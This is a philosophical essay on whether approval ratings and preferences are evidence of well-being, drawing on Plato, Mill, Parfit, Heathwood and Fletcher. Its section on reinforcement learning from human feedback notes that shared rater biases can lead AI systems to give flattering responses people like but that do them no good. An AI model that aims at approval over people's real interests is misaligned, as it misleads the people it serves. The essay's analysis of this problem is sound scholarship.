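# Can human approval ratings reveal what is good for people when well-being is partly objective?

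## What are approval ratings supposed to show?

Philosophers have long asked whether people's approval is a reliable guide to what benefits them. In Plato's *Gorgias* (c. 380 BC, translated by W.R.M. Lamb in 1925), Socrates imagines a doctor on trial before a jury of children, with a pastry cook as prosecutor. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and makes them swallow bitter drinks, while the cook has always given them as many nice things as they could eat. The doctor's only honest reply is "All this I did, my boys, for your health", and Socrates expects the children to respond with a loud outcry.

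The same pair appear earlier in the dialogue, competing over who knows which foods are good for the body. Socrates thinks that if the judges were boys, or men with no more sense than boys, the doctor would starve to death. He explains that the cook aims at what is pleasant and the doctor at what is best, and that a body can seem in good condition when only a doctor or a trainer could tell that it isn't.

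The children are honest, and they know better than the doctor how the medicine tasted. If the court wanted to know which of the two men had given them the nicer afternoon, their verdict would be excellent evidence. The court goes wrong when it treats that verdict as evidence about their health. A bigger jury wouldn't help, because the children make a shared error, meaning a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, so that averaging does not remove it.

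Plato's example is an easy case because everyone grants that doctors know about health, and we can check whether they are right. No one has comparable authority on whether a friendship or a career is good for someone, and adults know a great deal about their own lives that no expert does. That is a large part of why economists, hospitals, universities and AI developers ask people for their verdicts. What those verdicts can show depends on what well-being is, which kind of verdict people give, and how approval relates to a person's good.

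### Well-being

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes what is good for someone from what is simply good. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a good thing, but it isn't good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. Psychologists and self-help books may be right that marriage, exercise and keeping up with friends make lives go better, but Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, points out that this is advice about causes. Philosophers of welfare want to know what is good for a person in itself, apart from its effects.

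A patient who gives a clinic top marks may mean that it did her good. She may also mean that the nurses were admirable people. Only the first is a judgment about her own well-being, so the distinction matters to anyone who reads ratings.

Philosophers disagree about what well-being is. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. Theirs is a subjective theory, on which a thing is good for a person only because of her attitudes. Objective-list theorists hold that well-being consists in having several goods, at least some of which are objective, meaning good for a person whether or not she wants them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. Hybrid theorists hold that a good counts fully only when it is worth having and the person wants or enjoys it.

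### Four kinds of verdict

In ordinary talk and a fair amount of research, "preference" covers nearly anything people say or do in favour of something, which includes at least four different things.

One is a choice, where a person takes one of the options open to her. She judges the options as she believes them to be, before she has lived with the result. Economists give choices a special place partly for convenience. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from what people chose. Preferences inferred this way are called revealed preferences.

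Choices can be misleading evidence of what people prefer. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, the economist Koen Decancq repeats Hausman's example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. Juliet is in fact alive, so his real options are to die or to elope with her. He chooses death because he thinks she is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to eloping. Choices can also aim at something other than the chooser's own good. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, the philosopher Gil Hersch describes a mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger, knowing that she will stay hungry.

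A stated preference is an answer to a question about what one would choose or favour. The options are often hypothetical, and the answer usually has little consequence for the person giving it. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked survey respondents to consider pairs of options, such as two jobs that were almost identical, except that one paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep, while the other paid $140,000 and meant going to work at unusual hours. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them more subjective well-being (roughly, how good their lives would feel and seem to them). The two answers usually matched. When they differed, they did so systematically, and people's expectations about things like their sense of purpose, their family's happiness and their social status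 helped explain their stated choices. So even an honest stated preference does not always show which option a person expects to make her happiest.

Governments use both of these verdicts to value things that have no market price. In a discussion paper for the UK government, Fujiwara and Campbell include revealed and stated preference among the techniques for valuing things such as health and family stability.

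An approval rating is a judgment that a person expresses about an option or an experience, such as a thumbs-up, a score out of five, or a pick of the better of two. Picking the better of two essays resembles a choice, but it is still a judgment about the essays, because the rater does not receive the one she picks and need not bear the consequences of picking it.

When people give ratings also varies more than when they give the other verdicts. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish the weight an outcome has in a decision from how pleasant or unpleasant it is to experience. People can report how pleasant an experience is during it or afterwards. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the later reports contain systematic errors and can lead people to prefer a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than the alternative in some respect and better in none.

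People can also look back on an experience before they know how it turned out. A patient who rates her hip operation on the day she leaves hospital remembers the ward, the food and the surgeon's manner, but she doesn't yet know whether the hip will hold. If she rates the operation again a year later, she gives a hindsight rating, which is one made after the person has seen the consequences of what she is rating.

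A report of life satisfaction applies much more broadly, to the person's life as a whole. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives national statistics offices an exact wording in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025): "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 to 10. The question is meant to draw out a considered judgement rather than a passing mood. The OECD tells survey designers to ask it early, and not straight after questions about health or household finances, which might influence the answer. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected these reports in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). The OECD treats people's own evaluations as only one component of well-being, alongside measures of income, health, knowledge and skills, safety and social connections.

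One person can give four different verdicts about the same stretch of her life. Suppose a nurse says in a survey that she would always take a day job over a night job. A year later she takes a night job for the money. After a month she gives it two stars out of five, and in the same week she rates her satisfaction with life at 8. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because she answered about an imagined job, acted on a real offer, rated a month of shifts and then judged her life as a whole, including her children and her garden. But a researcher's conclusion about what is good for her will depend on which verdict the researcher calls "her preference".

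### How approval could bear on a person's good

Even if a verdict is sincere and everyone agrees on what it is about, it could bear on the person's well-being in two different ways.

The link between approval and well-being might be constitutive, meaning that a person's approval of something makes it good for her. Heathwood imagines a woman who has little interest in pleasure and wants to climb all the tallest peaks in the world. If desire theorists are right, reaching a summit is good for her because she wants to reach it, and without that desire it would benefit her only through side effects such as fitness.

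Or approval might be a sign, possibly a false one, that the thing is good for her. Hersch illustrates this evidential link with a drink that contains arsenic. If a woman knows what is in the glass, can judge what is good for her, and is acting for her own good, then her refusal to drink is a good sign that drinking it would be bad for her. Her refusal doesn't make it bad, because the arsenic would kill her whatever she thought of it. If she has never heard of arsenic, she may drink it happily, and then her choice is a false sign. She may even drink it knowingly, to prove to the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned, in which case she isn't choosing for her own good.

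In *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2012) defends the evidential reading for economics as a whole, arguing that economists can use the satisfaction of preferences as evidence of well-being without supposing that well-being consists in it. Hausman and McPherson (2009) had already made part of this case in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, where they argue that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman draws a comparison with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates says that the gods love what is holy because it is holy, and that their love doesn't make it so. Similarly, Hausman argues, well-informed people who are looking after themselves prefer a thing because it is good for them. Decancq admits to having trouble with part of the argument because Hausman never defines exactly what it is for something to be good for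 a person. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* instead defends a version of the constitutive view, on which welfare is getting what one prefers, given the right information.

If the link between approval and well-being is evidential, a rating can be wrong in the way a thermometer can, because what is good for the person is a separate fact. There is much less for a rating to be wrong about if the link is constitutive, meaning that approval is part of what makes something good for the person.

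A desire theorist, too, should treat a rating as evidence of what a person wants, or would want if she knew the facts. A thumbs-up expresses a desire but is not itself one, and people sometimes press the wrong button, or give five stars because the waiter is watching. They also want things because they mistake them for something else. In Heathwood's example, someone wants to drink a glass of sulfuric acid, thinking it is water. Desire theorists usually reply by counting only the desires that a person would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.

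Desire theorists and objective-list theorists still disagree once those errors are gone. If someone reports her attitudes honestly, has all the relevant facts, and still gives a low score to having friends, a desire theorist has no grounds for correcting her, but an objective-list theorist can say that she is wrong about her own good. Hedonists are closer to the objective-list side here, at least if pleasure is a feeling and not just whatever a person wants more of, because someone can misremember how pleasant a thing was and score it accordingly.

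For the same reason, the doctor's trial doesn't show which theory is true. The children presumably want to be healthy and stay alive, and they don't know that the bitter drink will help. A desire theorist can therefore reject their verdict as easily as Socrates does.

### How ratings train AI systems

AI developers use approval ratings both as a measure and to shape how a system behaves. The standard method for shaping behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as part of a wider habit of treating human preferences as an adequate stand-in for human values.

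The process starts with comparisons. A language model writes two or more responses to the same request, and a person marks which one is better. Developers gather a large number of these judgements and use them to train a second model, the preference model, which learns to predict which response people will prefer. It does so by giving every response a single number as its score. Then the developers train the original system against those scores. It writes a response, the preference model scores it, and the training adjusts the system so that high-scoring responses become more likely. At this stage no person needs to read the responses, because the preference model is standing in for the raters. (Some developers skip the separate preference model and adjust the system on the comparisons directly.)

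The scores rest on an assumption about how people judge. The common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out, is that people are "noisily" rational: they tend to pick the option with the higher value, but not every time. For two responses A and B with scores s(A) and s(B), it comes to this:

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s(A) − s(B))))

β represents how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the response with the higher score. With β set at 1, she has a 50% chance of preferring A if the scores are equal, about 73% if A is one point ahead, and about 88% if A is two points ahead. Training infers the scores from people's choices, so if about 73% of raters prefer A, the preference model learns to score A one point higher than B.

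The calculation does not depend on why the raters preferred A, which may have been more accurate or more flattering. The formula treats disagreement between raters as random noise around a true score, but people's departures from good judgement are often systematic, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. For instance, the way someone frames a question can shift the answer. A bias that most raters share therefore affects the score and can't be distinguished from quality. As with the children's jury, this is one way a system can end up giving people responses that they like but that do them no good.

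The rater is often a paid worker rather than the person who needed the answer, and she usually judges a response soon after reading it, before anyone has acted on it. She is therefore giving an approval rating of a text, which is rarely a hindsight rating and is far from a report on how anyone's life is going. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers conflate judgements about whether a response meets a particular standard with judgements about which response a person prefers all things considered. They would rather have developers align a system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards.

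Developers now also write principles for how the system should behave, have an AI model judge responses against them, and train on its judgments much as they would on a person's. Human approval is still involved, but some of it comes earlier, when people choose the principles.

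## Can something be good for a person who does not want it?

Suppose a woman has a friend who knows her well, sits with her when she is ill and likes her company. When a researcher asks her to rate the friendship, she gives it one star out of five. She is sincere, has all the facts about her friend and isn't in a passing bad mood. Philosophers disagree about whether she could still be wrong about how good the friendship is for her, because they disagree about what makes something good for a person.

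Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Most philosophers still sort them that way. Parfit closed with a fourth possibility, which philosophers now call the hybrid theory.

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, points out that these theories don't all answer the same question. Hedonists and objective-list theorists name the things that are good for people. Desire theorists explain why something is good for a person, and which things those are depends on what she desires. Fletcher likens this to the difference between the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them. A theorist whose list includes friendship can therefore say that the woman's friendship is good for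 her without asking what she wants, while a desire theorist has to find that out first.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

In the simplest form of hedonism, as Heathwood sets it out, the value of each pleasure or pain depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. On this view, friendship and knowledge are good because they make people happy, so they are worthless to the rare person who gets no pleasure from them.

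Parfit describes how some hedonists arrive at this view. They imagine someone who has all the things that other philosophers call good, such as knowledge, rational activity and an awareness of beauty, but who doesn't enjoy them and has no desire for them to continue. They then ask whether these things would still be good for him. We may be inclined to say no, and if that is right, it seems that the enjoyment was what mattered.

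Parfit doubts that pleasure is a single kind of feeling. Quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. On Parfit's account, they are alike in that people want these experiences while having them. Pains, likewise, are experiences that people do not want while having them. People who take certain drugs report that the sensation hasn't changed but that they no longer dislike it, and we would call those drugs painkillers. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On the version of hedonism that Parfit builds from this account, the torment was better for Freud.

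Even so, hedonists have to accept that something can be good for a person who doesn't want it. Fletcher, who treats hedonism as a list of goods with pleasure as its only item, imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic lapses and enjoys himself, hedonists must say that the pleasure was good for him, however much he wishes he hadn't had it.

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that gives its users perfect replicas of real experiences. Heathwood asks whether you would want your child to have a fine life with real relationships and achievements or a life on the machine that feels exactly the same. Many people choose the real life, although both contain the same pleasure, which suggests that something besides pleasure matters. Some hedonists reply that a deception you never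 discover can't harm you, and they suspect that we are imagining how upset we would be to find out. Their critics answer that if only pleasure matters, it is hard to see why finding out should upset anyone.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine mostly because they don't want to give up the life they already have. To test this, he told 72 American undergraduates that they were already on the machine and asked whether they wanted to return to their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to return when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when it was a life in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was the life of a multi-millionaire artist in Monaco.

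The answers about Monaco are puzzling because students had a good reason to leave the machine whether they cared about pleasant experiences or reality, yet half of them chose to stay. De Brigard attributes this to people valuing their status quo, even a virtual one. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another influence and points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

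If De Brigard divided the students evenly, each percentage comes from only about 24 people. Those who chose to stay in the machine may also have done so partly because leaving would mean losing everyone they thought of as family and friends, not just because they preferred what was familiar.

Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo by asking about somebody else's life. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% of the 82 people who read this version said a man called Boris should choose a life on the machine over a real one. Only 16% of the 79 people who read Nozick's original version said they would plug in. Weijers changed both whose life was at stake and the question, from what someone would do to what he should do, so the status quo may not account for the whole gap.

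These results considerably weaken the machine as an argument against hedonism, but they do little to support hedonism itself. Nearly half of Weijers's respondents still wanted Boris to have the real life. Some philosophers also argue, roughly, that trained philosophers' judgments about such cases should count for more than other people's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the expertise objection. But both groups' answers are stated preferences, and people can state a preference for reasons other than their own good. A father might refuse the machine because his children need him, so we can't infer from his refusal whether he would be better off on it.

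### Desire theory and three hard cases

Desire theorists can more easily explain what is wrong with life on the experience machine. A person on it wants real friends and real achievements and isn't getting them, so her life is going worse than she thinks.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a simple version of the theory. It covers only what a person wants for its own sake, and only while she still wants it. If she wants to switch on a CD player just to hear a band, only the music counts. The stronger the desire, the more it matters, so for a whole life:

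welfare = total strength of the desires she satisfies − total strength of the desires that go unsatisfied

Suppose a woman gets a friendship she wants with strength 6 but not a promotion she wants with strength 4. Her net score is 2.

Many philosophers find desire theory attractive because of Peter Railton's 1986 idea that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if she were rational and aware. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* adds that almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they look like objective goods. If someone had no interest in either, it would be at least as plausible to say that they do him no good as to say that they do.

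John Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. If a good life is one in which people get what they want, as desire theorists hold, counting grass could be the better life for him. Desire theorists might reply that no real person who knew the facts would want this, but Parfit thinks that defence is inadequate. If we agree that the man's preference could be bad for him even in an imaginary case, we have given up the idea that his preferences determine what is good for him.

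Heathwood accepts that the grass counter is doing well. Well-being is only one of the scales on which we judge lives, alongside excellence, virtue, dignity and achievement. The grass counter's life scores badly for excellence, which would explain why we pity him. But stopping him from counting would probably make him worse off. Heathwood also imagines twins in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the elevator music and the other listening to a Mozart piano concerto on headphones. If they want and enjoy their music equally, it is hard to see why the first twin should be worse off just because his music is worse.

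The twins example is persuasive, but it involves only an hour in a waiting room, whereas the grass counter devotes his life to his hobby. The reply can also seem too convenient, since a desire theorist can explain away almost any pitiable life by saying that it scores badly on some other scale. Heathwood anticipates this complaint and answers that writers on well-being routinely separate these scales. Bruckner, in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, instead thinks we are uneasy because we can't see what the grass counter sees in his hobby. The same goes for someone who wants a saucer of mud, or who wants to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. We might worry less about the grass counter if he could tell us why he finds counting grass so absorbing.

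Parfit's next case is an addictive drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first. It becomes painful if you wait more than an hour, but your ample supply means you never do. The injection isn't pleasant or painful either. You would mildly prefer not to be an addict. Say the morning desire has a strength of 9 and your wish not to be addicted a strength of 2. If we simply add these up, you gain 7 every day and the person who injected you has done you a favour, which Parfit finds implausible.

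We can't ignore every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony strongly wants it to stop and would much rather not have that desire, so this rule would imply that the agony isn't bad for her. Parfit's solution is to count only "global" desires, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. If you don't want a life of addiction, that desire counts and your cravings for the drug don't. But some people live in the moment and never form a view of their lives as a whole. Parfit's solution would imply that nothing is good for them, which is hard to believe.

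Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the case is possible. The addict badly wants the injection, knows he is getting it, and goes on wanting it while it happens, yet supposedly feels no pleasure. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience that someone wants while having it is pleasant, so the injection would be pleasant too. The drug then looks much like a morning coffee that you crave and always get, and it no longer seems bad for you.

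Heathwood has another reply, which leads to the opposite conclusion about the injections. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood argues that the desires that matter to well-being are those in which something genuinely attracts a person, not those that merely dispose her to go and get it. If the injections hold no appeal for the addict, satisfying his desire for them does him no good. This reply makes it harder to use choices as evidence of what is good for people. If a man goes back to the same slot machine every evening, his choices alone don't show whether it attracts him or he is merely disposed to keep playing.

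In the last of Parfit's cases, you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. (Philosophers call this case the stranger on the train, after a version set on a train.) You feel for him and strongly want him to be cured. You never meet again, and he is later cured without your knowing. A theory that counts every desire implies that his cure makes your life go better, which is hard to believe.

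Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's own life. But this excludes a devoted fan's desire for her team to win, and the win is surely good for her. Another proposal is to count a desire only if the person learns that she got what she wanted. This counts the fan's desire and excludes your desire that a stranger be cured, if you never hear of the cure. But it also implies that a husband's secret infidelity doesn't make his wife worse off if she never finds out and it affects nothing else she cares about. Some philosophers accept that the stranger's cure does benefit you. In 2005 Heathwood thought the simple theory was probably false because of this problem, and he later wrote that the problem still had no generally accepted solution.

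If events that a person never learns about can make her life better or worse, her ratings will not reflect them. The deceived wife may give her marriage the highest rating. On a desire theory without the awareness requirement, she is wrong about how well her life is going, because she strongly wants a faithful husband and does not have one.

Desire theorists can also say that something is good for a person who doesn't want it yet. Heathwood imagines having no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine that he would love. He would be better off trying it, because he would come to want it strongly. In a much more extreme case, a billionaire offers to move him to a city that doesn't appeal to him, with new friends and a new career that he doesn't want, and to give him a pill that will gradually make him want all of it. Heathwood thinks that he would be better off accepting, though he wouldn't accept.

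Being glad afterwards isn't enough to show that a choice was the better one. Parfit imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* when he could have gone to a party. He never regrets it, but he wouldn't have regretted the party either. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit solves this by comparing how glad he would have been in each case. A hindsight rating normally covers only the option the person took, so it gives only half of this comparison.

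### Which goods belong on the list?

Objective-list theorists can say that the grass counter is missing something, the addict gains nothing from his injections and the stranger's cure is good only for the stranger, but they need a list of what is good and bad for people. Parfit suggests that the good things might include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty, and that the bad things might include being deceived or manipulated. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) lists loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure, and argues that people's considered judgments support the theory.

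Almost everyone wants not to be deceived by the people close to them. A desire theorist says that deception is bad for us because we don't want it. Parfit describes the opposing view, that we don't want it because it is bad for us. Many people find the second explanation closer to their own reasons.

Objective-list theory looks weakest when a person has no interest in a supposed good. Heathwood describes a man who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity completely hollow and is much happier working as a carpenter and playing softball after work. It is hard to believe that going through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake would improve his life, and the people who love him wouldn't push him to do it. We also don't reward people with things they don't care about at all. Railton called a conception of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if that good might fail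 in any way to engage the person.

Fletcher replies by choosing his list of goods carefully. Its six items are achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and each includes some positive attitude as a necessary part. A person can't achieve something without having aimed at it, and two people who feel no affection for each other aren't friends. So nobody can have these goods and be entirely indifferent to them. They are still objective, because a person's friendship is good for her whether or not she also wants to have friends or thinks that friendship matters. Fletcher thinks desire theorists are right that people whose lives go well tend to be engaged in their lives, but wrong to conclude that things are good because people want them.

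On Fletcher's theory, a researcher has to find out why the woman gave a one-star rating, because she could give the same rating whether or not she has a friendship. If she feels no affection for her friend, she doesn't have a friendship, and the low rating is a sign that the good is missing. If she is fond of her friend but thinks friendship is a waste of time, she has the good and underrates it.

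Rice addresses the objection more directly, arguing that things can benefit people who have no positive attitude towards them. *The Desirability of the Good*, a 2025 defence of objective-list theory, gives everyday examples that suggest the same. People may hardly notice how they benefit from close ties to parents or siblings until a conversation or a loss makes them aware of it. They then tend to say that these ties had been valuable all along. Similarly, most people give little thought to their health until they fall ill.

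A desire theorist can answer that people who are used to being healthy still want to be healthy, even if they rarely think about it. The cases show that people overlook goods they would miss, but not that something can be good for a person who would never care about it under any circumstances, which is the case Railton had in mind. The carpenter's case is closer to Railton's, and there the desire theorist's verdict seems more natural. An objective-list theorist may be able to accept that verdict by leaving knowledge off the list, as Fletcher does, or by counting only meaningful knowledge.

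Critics also call the list arbitrary. Heathwood asks why these items belong on it and not others. It is also unclear how to compare them, for instance how much knowledge would make up for losing a friend. Some list theorists, called perfectionists, explain what belongs on the list with a single principle, that what is good for people is to develop the capacities that are essential to or distinctive of human beings.

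Fletcher does without such a principle and says that "all explanation stops somewhere". Hedonists have no informative answer to why pleasure is good for us, and desire theorists have none to why getting what we want is good for us. Fletcher does offer a way to test whether something, such as friendship, belongs on the list. We imagine two people with exactly the same goods, then give one of them a friendship. If she now seems better off, that is some evidence that friendship belongs on the list, and if the two still seem equal, that is some evidence that it doesn't. These judgments can mislead, because we may be thinking of the useful things that friends do for us. Fletcher also tries not to count the same good twice. He suggests that where knowledge seems good for someone, the real good may be that she achieved what she set out to learn.

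*The Desirability of the Good* proposes a test for whether something is good for people, with five conditions: most people want it most of the time; most of those who get it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it before; the satisfaction lasts; people who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it; and people miss it badly when they lose it. Revenge fails the test because the satisfaction soon fades. Friendship passes, partly because many shy people start to want it only after someone persuades them to try it. Every condition is about what people want or enjoy, so a critic could say that this is desire theory again. The paper answers that desires reveal which things are good without making them good.

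The lists still don't match. Rice includes autonomy and knowledge, while Fletcher includes neither, though he leaves autonomy open for further testing. Both include pleasure, but *The Desirability of the Good* doubts that pleasure is an objective good, because it generally doesn't bring lasting satisfaction. Friendship or loving relationships appear on both lists, and the 2025 paper defends friendship too. So the charge of arbitrariness is stronger against the disputed goods than against friendship, the good at issue for the woman and her friend.

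Fletcher adds that even if something would be good for a person, others may have no right to impose it on her. An objective-list theorist can think the woman is wrong about her friendship and still leave her alone.

### Three meanings of "partly objective"

Parfit thought that hedonists and objective-list theorists might each be half right. Perhaps what is good for a person is to have knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting these things, and either part alone has little or no value. Hedonists argue that because knowledge without enjoyment seems worthless, only the enjoyment was good, but this assumes that the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts.

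This is the hybrid theory, and *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* gives two reasons for its appeal. Hybrid theorists needn't worry about the grass counter, because the thing must have objective value, or about the carpenter, because the person must have a positive attitude towards it. A drawback of Parfit's version is that pleasure in many other kinds of thing, such as a lazy afternoon, would have no value. The objection in the paper's title concerns people who lack the relevant desires. Someone with severe depression, for example, may stop wanting her friends altogether. It seems odd to say that her friends then do her little or no good, when they may be the best thing left in her life.

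Someone who says that well-being is "partly objective" could mean any of three things.

1. **Some of the goods on the list are objective.** A person's life might go better because she has friends, whether or not she wants them, and also because she enjoys her food. This is ordinary objective-list theory.
2. **Objective goods count only if the person endorses them.** Friendship has a worth of its own, but it benefits her only once she wants, enjoys or values it.
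3. **Desires count only if their objects are worthwhile.** She benefits from getting what she wants, as desire theorists say, except when what she wants is worthless.

The last two are both hybrid theories, but they can differ on how much a person benefits. Suppose a friendship has a worth of 9 and the woman wants it with a strength of 2, while crosswords have a worth of 3 and she wants them with a strength of 8. If endorsement determines only whether a good benefits her, and the good's worth determines how much, the friendship does her three times as much good as the crosswords. If worth determines only which desires count, and their strength determines how much she benefits, the crosswords do her four times as much good. (Hybrid theorists could also combine the two numbers in other ways.) Ratings that track how strongly people want things would be a good guide to the size of the benefit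 only in the second case.

The endorsement requirement must also specify when the person has to endorse the thing. A shy man who doesn't want friends may be very glad of them a year after he makes some. If friendships benefit him only while he endorses them, they do him no good at first. If it is enough that he would endorse them after living with them, they may benefit him from the start, and his rating in the first week is a poor guide to whether they do.

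The table applies each theory to the woman who sincerely gives a real friendship one star. It sets aside the friendship's useful effects, such as having someone to drive her to hospital.

| Theory | Meaning of "partly objective" | What her low rating suggests | Could the friendship still be good for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | None of the three | She gets little pleasure from it | Yes, if she enjoys it more than she reports |
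| Desire theory | None of the three | She has little desire for it | Only if she wants it more than her rating suggests, or will come to want it |
| Objective-list theory | Some goods on the list are objective | She has a low opinion of it, and may be getting little pleasure from it | Yes, even if her opinion never changes |
| Hybrid theory with an endorsement requirement | Objective goods count only if endorsed | She has something worthwhile but doesn't endorse it | Little or not at all until she endorses it, or yes if it is enough that she would endorse it later |
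| Hybrid theory with a worthiness requirement | Desires count only if their objects are worthwhile | She has little desire for it, though it is worth wanting | Little or not at all, unless she wants it more than her rating suggests |

The woman's case is unusual. As Heathwood notes, the things on objective lists tend to be things people want and enjoy, so for most people the theories lead to the same conclusion about how well their lives are going. Most people with a friend like hers would want and enjoy the friendship, so it would be good for them on every theory in the table.

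## How could a rating be evidence of an objective good?

If a friendship can be good for a woman who gives it one star, her rating doesn't settle whether it is good for her. But it may still be evidence, because she has spent years with her friend and the researcher who asked for the rating has never met either of them.

### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), made the best-known case for trusting people who have this kind of experience. Mill wanted to show that some pleasures are better in kind than others, not just stronger or longer-lasting. His test was to ask people who have experienced two pleasures which one they prefer. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not out of moral duty, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they would put up with more discontent to have it, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is so much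 better in quality that quantity hardly matters.

Mill was confident that people who know both kinds of life prefer one that uses their intellect, feelings and imagination to one of bodily pleasure. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". If the fool disagrees, Mill argued, that is because he knows only his own side of the question.

Suppose we asked Socrates and the fool to rate their own lives out of ten. The fool might well give himself a 9 and Socrates a 5, and a researcher who compared the scores would conclude that the fool has the better life. Mill's test instead relies on one person who knows both lives to compare them. Few ratings are made this way. A diner who gives a restaurant four stars hasn't eaten at the one next door that evening, and a worker who compares two chatbot answers has read both but hasn't acted on either.

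The obvious objection is that people who know both pleasures often choose the lower one. In an essay on Mill and beer, the philosopher Steven Hales describes beer lovers' friends who, when offered both, would choose a can of Budweiser over a snifter of a fine ale called Three Philosophers. Hales calls these friends untutored, so Mill could reply that they can't yet appreciate the ale and aren't competent to judge it. That reply is harder to make about a brewer who knows both beers well and still chooses the Budweiser after mowing the lawn.

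One of Mill's two replies is that people choose the nearer good out of "infirmity of character" while knowing that it is less valuable. For example, they ruin their health for some indulgence, though they know that health is the greater good. If so, their choices are bad evidence of which good is greater, but they would answer correctly if we asked them. So anyone who uses Mill's test should ask for people's considered verdicts and be wary of inferring them from choices. Economists do roughly the opposite when they use revealed preferences.

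Mill's other reply is that many people who settle for lower pleasures can no longer enjoy the higher ones. He compares the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant. Young people take jobs that leave them no time for their intellectual tastes, so they lose those tastes and turn to the pleasures they can still enjoy. He doubts that anyone who stayed equally open to both kinds of pleasure has ever calmly preferred the lower.

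This second reply could make the test impossible to fail. If we treat a retired teacher's new preference for television as proof that she has lost her capacity for poetry, then every judge we count as competent will prefer poetry. We would need a separate check of her competence, such as whether she can still follow a difficult poem and is sometimes moved by one. I suspect some people would pass this check and still prefer television.

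Mill has a better answer to the brewer, though he doesn't spell it out. The brewer wants a can this afternoon, but he wouldn't agree to drink nothing else for the rest of his life. Mill's strongest claim is about what people would give up permanently, and a single choice on a hot day is little evidence of that.

Mill's text is unclear on whether the judges' preferences make the higher pleasures better or are evidence that they are better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* favours the second reading, mainly because Mill explains the preferences by the judges' sense of dignity, which makes them refuse to sink to a lower kind of life. If so, they are responding to a value that the higher life would have whatever they thought of it. On this reading, Mill's judges could help us find out which things belong on an objective list.

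Mill also argues that no one else could decide, since even to find out which of two pains is sharper, we have to ask people who have felt both. That is a good reason to ask experienced people first, but their judgments can be unreliable even if we have no others to go on.

### Do we need a theory of well-being to trust a preference?

Economists face Mill's problem on a larger scale. In cost-benefit analysis, they estimate what people would pay for something like cleaner air, then treat that amount as a measure of how strongly people prefer it, and the preference as a measure of how much it would benefit them. Hausman and McPherson think economists can keep much of this method if they treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people. On their view, this evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Hausman's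 later version, which Hersch sets out, also requires that people have true beliefs about their options.

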